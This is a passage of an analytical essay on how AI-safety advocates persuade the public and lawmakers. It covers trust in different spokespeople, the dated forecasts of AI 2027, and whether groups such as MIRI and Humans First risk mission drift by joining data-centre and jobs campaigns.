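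Nobody knows how long these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions right after people read or heard the message. Research on other subjects suggests that much of the change would fade. In a large British experiment on political persuasion by chatbots, published in *Science* in December 2025, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Participants in that experiment had discussed a political issue with a chatbot, so the effect of a few headlines about AI might well fade sooner. A campaign trying to influence an election would probably have to repeat its message many times.

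### Who is believed?

No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same warning about superintelligence from a scientist, an AI company employee, a parent and a priest. Advocates therefore have to rely on evidence about whom people trust in general.

Scientists start with the advantage of public trust. In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2024, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest, but the figure was 88% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, also found that trust in scientists differed by party, although it did not find AI itself to be a polarised issue. A campaign that uses only scientists as spokespeople could therefore make AI more partisan.

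Employees of AI companies know more about unreleased systems than almost anyone, but listeners have reason to suspect their motives. In the Seismic survey, 42% of people thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. People may be more willing to trust an employee who criticises the company, because they distrust developers partly for being likely to defend their own products.

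Parents can speak from experience about what chatbots have done to their families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. His father testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety, then rose when the press reported on such deaths. Searches are a crude measure, and people may have responded to the story rather than to who told it. The Raines' experience makes them credible witnesses about chatbots and children, but it would not help them convince a sceptic that a future machine will escape human control.

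Campaigners may overestimate how much Americans trust clergy. In a late 2024 Gallup poll, 30% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of clergy high or very high, compared with 76% for nurses. However, someone who distrusts clergy in general may still trust their own minister. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s that found people's votes depended heavily on conversations with respected members of their own communities. A minister who raises AI with a congregation might therefore be more persuasive than a bishop on television, but this too is untested.

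Sherman wants regular people to talk to their own communities about AI, because he thinks safety researchers sound like "strangers from a foreign land". Some advocates also suspect that the public ignores the danger because so many of the best-known people warning about it are white men with technical jobs. Surveys find that women worry more than men, though this explanation might lead us to expect the opposite. But women may have reached that view without listening to those men, so different speakers could still help.

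### Too casual or too careful

The programmer and blogger Alex Wennerberg thinks the tone of people who warn about AI makes them hard to believe. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 11 November 2026), he complained about two safety researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, in a tone that Wennerberg compared to announcing that many of his colleagues also liked a particular card game. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, had buried a similarly frightening estimate in a long post full of qualifications. Wennerberg thought the protesters of Stop AI, whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", were at least clear.

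Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere. He suggests that they have trained themselves to stay calm so that they can think clearly, and that this looks very strange to everyone else. Most people who expected to die next year would be frantic. Listeners often judge whether a warning is real by how the speaker behaves, so a researcher who sounds relaxed about extinction can seem not to mean it. (Wennerberg also suspects that the researchers secretly enjoy the idea of an apocalypse, but he has no evidence for this beyond the style of their stories.)

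Shlegeris had a good reason for some of his qualifications. He gave "maybe 20%" as the chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year, a figure that included wars or biological attacks that most people would survive. Without that explanation, readers would have thought he was predicting extinction. He could have kept the explanation and still put the main point in the first sentence.

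People can be honest about uncertainty without losing much trust. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues gave people facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and less than a vague verbal warning that the figure might be wrong. Advocates may therefore keep more trust by giving a range such as "between 5% and 30%" than by relying on words like "possibly" and "arguably", though nobody has tested this for predictions of extinction.

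Hubinger says that AI may kill everyone and works for a company that builds it, which Wennerberg finds as odd as his tone. Even if Hubinger sounded more upset, he would still have to explain why he thinks his work makes the disaster less likely. Doctors give terrible news calmly, and patients don't usually conclude that the doctor is lying, but doctors also recommend a treatment that fits the diagnosis.

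### *AI 2027* and its dates

A forecast with dates is much easier to check than a general warning. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the coming years almost month by month. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027. The mass killing that Pinker quoted comes from one of the scenario's two endings.

The authors graded their predictions for 2025 in February 2026. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures, such as test scores, had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of their other predictions were on schedule. If progress continued at that rate, a development they had expected after 24 months, in April 2027, would take about 37 months and arrive around May 2028. Authors who grade their own predictions may be generous, but these authors published a figure showing that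 they had predicted progress would be faster than it was, and other people could check the test scores.

This is an advantage over advocates who only say that superintelligence is coming. As Karnofsky complained in 2012, the Singularity Institute had set itself few tests it could fail, while *AI 2027* set dozens. But the grades cover the easiest part of the forecast. A correct prediction about programming tests in 2025 makes the authors more credible on the speed of progress, but it is very little evidence of whether a later machine would try to kill people.

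The forecast dates have also moved. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo already considered 2028 a better central estimate than 2027, and he later pushed his forecast further back. The *Guardian* reported this in January 2026 under a headline about an expert delaying AI's "possible destruction of humanity". By November the group had moved closer to its original date, and according to Wennerberg its members expected an AI able to match the work of a leading company's researchers sometime in 2027.

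Forecasters should change their minds in response to new evidence, and moving a predicted date sometimes earlier and sometimes later is a better sign than always postponing it, as doomsday prophets tend to do. People who read only headlines are unlikely to notice the difference. Headlines also mix up several events, since an AI that can do research, a superintelligence and human extinction could be years apart or never happen.

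The title *AI 2027* added to the confusion between a most likely year and a confident prediction. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can truthfully call it the most likely year while still thinking there is an 80% chance that it is wrong. If 2027 passes quietly, critics will say that the prediction failed and cite the website's name as support.

The detailed story has a similar drawback. Readers remember biological weapons and drones better than they remember an abstract argument, but every added detail makes it less likely that events will happen exactly as described. Trippenbach and colleagues thought that *AI 2027* had won brief media attention but had not moved the public to act, because the story seemed unrealistic to most people. It did reach some important readers, including Vice President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it.

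No experiment has measured how *AI 2027* or its revisions affected public trust. Its checkable predictions probably gain more credibility with officials and researchers than its errors lose, because these readers can read the grades and follow the reasons for each change. For everyone else, it would be safer to give a range of years and list the results that would change it. That forecast would be harder to mock in 2028, but it would probably have attracted fewer readers in 2025.

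## Can an advocacy group widen its appeal and keep its mission?

Campaigns about jobs, children and data centres attract many people who would never go to a protest about extinction. A group that fears superintelligence can gain allies by joining these campaigns, but it may then spend years winning laws that do nothing about superintelligence. This would be mission drift, in which an organisation gradually replaces its founding aim with aims that bring it support. The people involved may not notice, because each step can look like a sensible compromise.

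Advocates disagree about whether to seek wider appeal at the risk of weakening their mission. Some would keep working through experts and officials, and others want a broad coalition. A few think advocates should state their whole claim and accept the consequences.

### Working through experts

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argued that AI safety had two political advantages, credible experts and a public that already favoured regulation without being organised to do so, and that a movement could destroy both.

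People join a movement because of a specific demand, and they judge the movement by whether it wins. But nobody knows yet which laws would do most to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the best guess changes with the technology. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. A few experts can easily drop such a demand, but thousands of members may feel betrayed if their movement drops it. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths. A movement to reduce the risk of extinction has no such measure of progress, so Leicht expected more popular causes, such as hostility to big companies, to take over.

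He also thought that politicians care about protesters mainly as a sign of what other voters think. If 5,000 people turn up unprompted, many more probably agree with them, but the same turnout is much weaker evidence of wider support if a foundation paid to recruit them. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws, after the broadcaster Steve Bannon and other conservatives campaigned against it. Leicht believed the campaign worked because the opposition was plainly genuine.

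His example also supports his opponents, since popular pressure won that vote. Experts have also influenced policy by working privately with officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump cancelled the order, and the EU has delayed parts of the act. Private agreement with officials can end when those officials leave office, unless voters would punish their successors for changing course.

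Leicht still wants some public involvement. He recommends small organisations that speak for a particular group on a narrow subject, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Other causes are less likely to take over such an organisation, because it never promised to represent everyone who dislikes AI. But it is also unlikely to ask for limits on superintelligence, so others would still have to ask for them.

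### Joining other campaigns

The progressive organiser Alex McCoy told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. He thought AI safety could never match the industry's money unless it allied with people who had power of their own. In his view, lost jobs, surveillance and data centres are all symptoms of the same problem, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power.

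John Sherman, whom the Center for AI Safety dismissed in 2025, worries mainly about extinction but wants to raise the subject by "side roads". He imagines talking to a family in Ohio about the father's job, the teenager's chatbot and the data centre behind the school. He told advocates who refuse to do this that they were stuck.

Turnout is the best evidence for this approach. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco protest where MIRI's president Nate Soares spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that town-hall meetings about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), local opponents had by July blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars.

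But these people did not come to talk about superintelligence, and nobody seems to have measured how many of them later supported limits on it. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why extinction activists and data-centre protesters had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some opponents of the industry dismiss extinction warnings as hype. Some safety advocates, in turn, think data-centre campaigners greatly exaggerate the buildings' water use, and the article supports that view. In a coalition, each side would have to work with people it believes are spreading a falsehood.

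McCoy's diagnosis also omits the problem of control. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it would be as dangerous in an accountable public laboratory as in a billionaire's company, so a coalition could break up every large AI company without removing the danger.

The climate movement has similar internal disputes but holds together. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that this is because the movement's members share the overall goal of slowing and reversing warming. She wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on a shared goal.

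### Saying all of it

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) wrote that safety researchers "have to be non-compromising in their position" to widen the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as politically acceptable. He offered no evidence for this, and he also passed on advice to avoid polarising ideas and overly vivid disaster scenarios. Advocates can follow most of this advice at once by stating their claims calmly without weakening them.

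Soares made the same distinction in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He accused many advocates of cowardice, by which he meant leaving out their beliefs rather than stating them politely. He thought listeners take their cue from the speaker, so seeming ashamed of a belief invites others to look down on it. At one dinner, he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, but their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that this could start within three years.

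Soares's other evidence was the response to a book he had written with Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. This surprised Soares, but the sample was small and not random. Even with a random sample of seven, the true share of such people who would praise the book could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Soares also acknowledged that most elected officials declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. Their silence matters more than the endorsements, because Congress would have to vote for any law.

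A dispute over a California bill, SB 1047, shows how hard it is to test whether bluntness works. As Soares describes it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed in 2024. One of the bill's drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that it had been too mild to make sense, because people who believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both views. The drafter was later surprised by the endorsements for the book, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

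Gabriel Alfour, whose group ControlAI takes warnings about superintelligence directly to lawmakers, thinks such disputes miss the real obstacle. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that policy organisations worry about respectability because they assume officials need persuading, when most officials have never heard the claim. If he is right, advocates can achieve a lot with little effort by stating their concerns plainly to officials. That advantage should shrink as the subject becomes familiar, and far fewer officials can still be unaware of it after the warnings of September 2026.

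In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander observed that moderates and MIRI each believe their own message and also think it works better as publicity than the other's. Both have an obvious motive to think it works better, because they then don't have to choose between honesty and success.

### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI has tried plain speech for longer than most groups. It previously relied on technical research, but in December 2020 Soares reported that its main research effort since 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, chief executive Malo Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

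Bourgon gave two main reasons. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, so research seemed to have less time to succeed. Second, the public and politicians had reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to prevent a disaster, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

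One staff member dissented in a footnote, saying they thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity and should aim technical arguments at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It gave three reasons for refusing to soften this message: many other organisations already compromised, though their staff often agreed with MIRI in private; audiences could tell when someone was managing them; and a weaker message would never motivate so drastic a measure. The last reason is the most convincing if MIRI is right about the danger, because a senator who has heard only about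 reporting rules has no reason to vote for a shutdown.

MIRI did compromise on what it asked for. While working towards a shutdown, it also asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development if they later decided to. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone can still support this. MIRI could therefore propose a modest first step without playing down its fears.

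The strategy also called for a short book for general readers. MIRI was still building up its communications team, which by its own account had two people at the start of 2024. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI (2025) called the launch a success.

Sales figures do not appear to be public. Soares had asked supporters to preorder the book to help it onto the bestseller lists, so its place there partly reflects how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed with it. The economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry were among those who praised the book before publication. In a critical review for Asterisk magazine, quoted by a commenter under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Clara Collier found the book more accessible but less coherent than its authors' earlier writing.

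Donations are clearer evidence on this question than the bestseller list. In December 2025 MIRI (2025) held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reported a total of about $3.4 million, well short of the target but MIRI's best result ever. Individual supporters gave $1.8 million of this, and the rest was matching money. With later gifts, MIRI roughly tripled its reserves. The new strategy had evidently not driven donors away, but donations are weak evidence of how voters see it.

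In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. In September, according to Common Dreams, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a government agency for AI. It is much closer to MIRI's demands than anything in SB 1047. But nobody outside the meeting can tell how much it influenced Sanders. He met many other people, and he cited Geoffrey Hinton when he repeated his demands in November.

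MIRI's turn to the public changed its method but did not in itself change its mission. The organisation had abandoned its founding aim of hastening superintelligence in about 2003, because Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence would not automatically make a machine moral, not because MIRI wanted to be more popular. Since then it has tried community-building, mathematics, engineering and now publicity in pursuit of roughly the same end.

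Publicity brings a different danger, because an organisation that attracts readers and donors by raising an alarm has a reason to keep raising it. MIRI partly anticipated this when it planned to keep talking to technical audiences, because only they could hold its claims to a high standard. It could go further by publishing a list of results that would make it less worried.

### Humans First and the party labels

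Humans First began as an attempt to unite the left and the right. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces it to Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's programme *War Room*, who discussed the idea with leaders of the Center for AI Safety in 2025. The center helped set up the group and lent it money. Humans First launched in March 2026, with McCoy leading its left-wing coalition and Amy Kremer leading its right-wing one. Kremer, a Tea Party activist and longtime supporter of President Trump, had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

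The alliance lasted about a month. In April Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that the original plan was a great idea in theory, but that the left and the right spoke and worked too differently. In Transformer's view, a significant part was also played by attacks from Trump's allies, who accused Humans First of being an "astroturf" group, a fake grassroots campaign, on behalf of effective altruists. McCoy and Allen both left.

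Leicht had predicted the astroturf charge the year before, and the new label did not end it. In *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien accused Humans First of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to set up its protests. Spitfire News had already criticised the group for its right-wing allies. The loan made such accusations easier to make. Kremer said the group had not repaid it and declined to say how much it was. Publishing the amount would have given most people less reason to guess, though it would not have satisfied hostile critics.

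The conservative label did help Humans First collect signatures that a progressive organisation could hardly have obtained. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the most powerful new AI models examined and approved before release. This demand was also fairly close to the concerns of the center that had set up the group.

Humans First then turned to data centres. In July it joined a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a data centre planned by CoreWeave. Some progressives had written to Renee Spaziani, one of the local organisers, with concerns about the group's politics, but she learned about Kremer's part in the rally of 6 January only on the day of the protest. More than 30 people came, both Democrats and Republicans, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First except its name. The group could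 add the protest to a national list, but the protesters had not joined a campaign about AI safety.

Republicans and Democrats are almost equally worried about AI, so advocates could lose support if one party adopts the cause. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, says they must avoid the polarisation of climate change "at all costs". Support from both parties also matters for passing laws and treaties. A law needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses of Congress, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Even a majority party usually falls well short of two-thirds.

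Separate organisations can cooperate without sharing a label. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration of principles on AI. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes it as the work of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. A union could sign without having to defend Kremer, and a conservative broadcaster could sign without having to defend the union. But signing requires little commitment, and these groups might still disagree once Congress had a bill to vote on.

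### A moratorium on data centres

Early in 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, the bill would stop the largest new data center projects until federal rules met environmental, labour and AI safety criteria. Should a group that exists to prevent extinction support it?

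Left-wing writers disagree about the idea too. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presented a moratorium as the basis for a broad working-class coalition, citing angry suburban homeowners in Missouri and conservative farmers in Michigan. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), in the same magazine, called blocking data centres a tempting shortcut that would not give the public control over how AI develops.

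A group focused on extinction risk would gain experience of winning and allies in places where it has none. A moratorium also addresses one of Leicht's objections, because everyone can see whether a building goes up. But the number of buildings is a poor measure of the danger.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 20 for research and 80 for its customers. It plans to double both every year, so research would get 40 units after one year, 80 after two and 160 after three. A moratorium then fixes the total at 100. The company can still give its researchers 40 units and then 80 by serving fewer customers, so its research doesn't have to fall behind the plan until the third year.

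A real company would not want to lose so many customers, so a moratorium might slow its research sooner. But the company could also install better chips in its existing buildings or build abroad. If AI can improve itself through software alone, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, the company might not need new buildings. It is therefore uncertain how long a moratorium would delay advanced AI. The delay would help prevent extinction only if researchers used it to learn how to control advanced AI, or governments used it to agree on limits.

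The group would also have to give things up. It would campaign beside people whose claims about water it may consider false, and would have to correct them or stay quiet. It might lose supporters who want safe AI but also want more of it. The cause could become more partisan. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) described Democrats adopting data-centre moratoriums and running on AI safety before the midterm elections. A Republican farmer fighting a data centre next to his land may still refuse to support a bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

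The group's mission would be in most danger if the companies offered its allies a good deal. A developer could pay for its own electricity, recycle its water and give money to local schools. Many residents would then have what they wanted and could reasonably stop campaigning. The extinction group would have spent its time and reputation delaying a data centre by a year, and its own question would have dropped out of the debate, as Drexler's did in nanotechnology.

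### How to recognise mission drift

A group can protect itself by deciding what it wants before it has allies to disappoint. These questions would help:

| Question | Sign of a coalition | Sign of mission drift |
|---|---|---|
| If the coalition won everything it asked for, would the risk of extinction fall? | The group can explain how | The group talks only about momentum |
| Which demand will the group never trade away? | It published the demand before joining | It rewrites the demand after each negotiation |
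| What if opponents satisfy only its allies? | It keeps campaigning | It declares victory |
| Do new supporters take up the group's own cause? | It asks them and counts | It assumes that they will |
| Can it state its full claim and correct its allies? | It does both in public | It keeps quiet to avoid a quarrel |

Humans in Control was founded in January 2026 to appeal to both parties. Its principles include helping people instead of replacing them, which almost anyone could support, but it also says its ultimate goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. If the group later spends all its time on jobs, members can hold its leaders to that goal. MIRI's off-switch could serve a similar purpose for a group that doesn't want to demand a complete halt, since it is specific enough for outsiders to check.

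A group could test whether data-centre campaigns are a source of new supporters by writing to 1,000 people in a town who signed a petition against a data centre and 1,000 similar people who did not, asking them all to contact their representative about a treaty on superintelligence. If 60 of the signers do it and only 20 of the others, the campaigns are a good place to find supporters. They may not have changed anyone's mind, though, because people who sign one petition are generally more willing to act on another request. If the two numbers are about the same, data-centre campaigns probably don't lead people to support the treaty as Sherman hopes, at least in that town.

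Keeping quiet is harder to detect because nobody records what a speaker left out. A group could check for this by comparing its speeches at coalition events with what it tells its own donors. If it warns donors about extinction but talks to the crowd only about electricity bills, it is either hiding its aim from the public or exaggerating it to the donors. It need not open every speech with extinction, but it should give the same answer to anyone who asks what it ultimately wants.

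In November 2026 Sanders asked "the new Democratic majority" for a data-centre moratorium, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A group focused on extinction risk could support this package without compromising its mission, since the pause and the ban bear directly on that risk. But Congress may well take up the parts separately, and the moratorium already has many supporters. The group should therefore tell its allies now whether it would accept the moratorium alone, and what it would still ask for afterwards.
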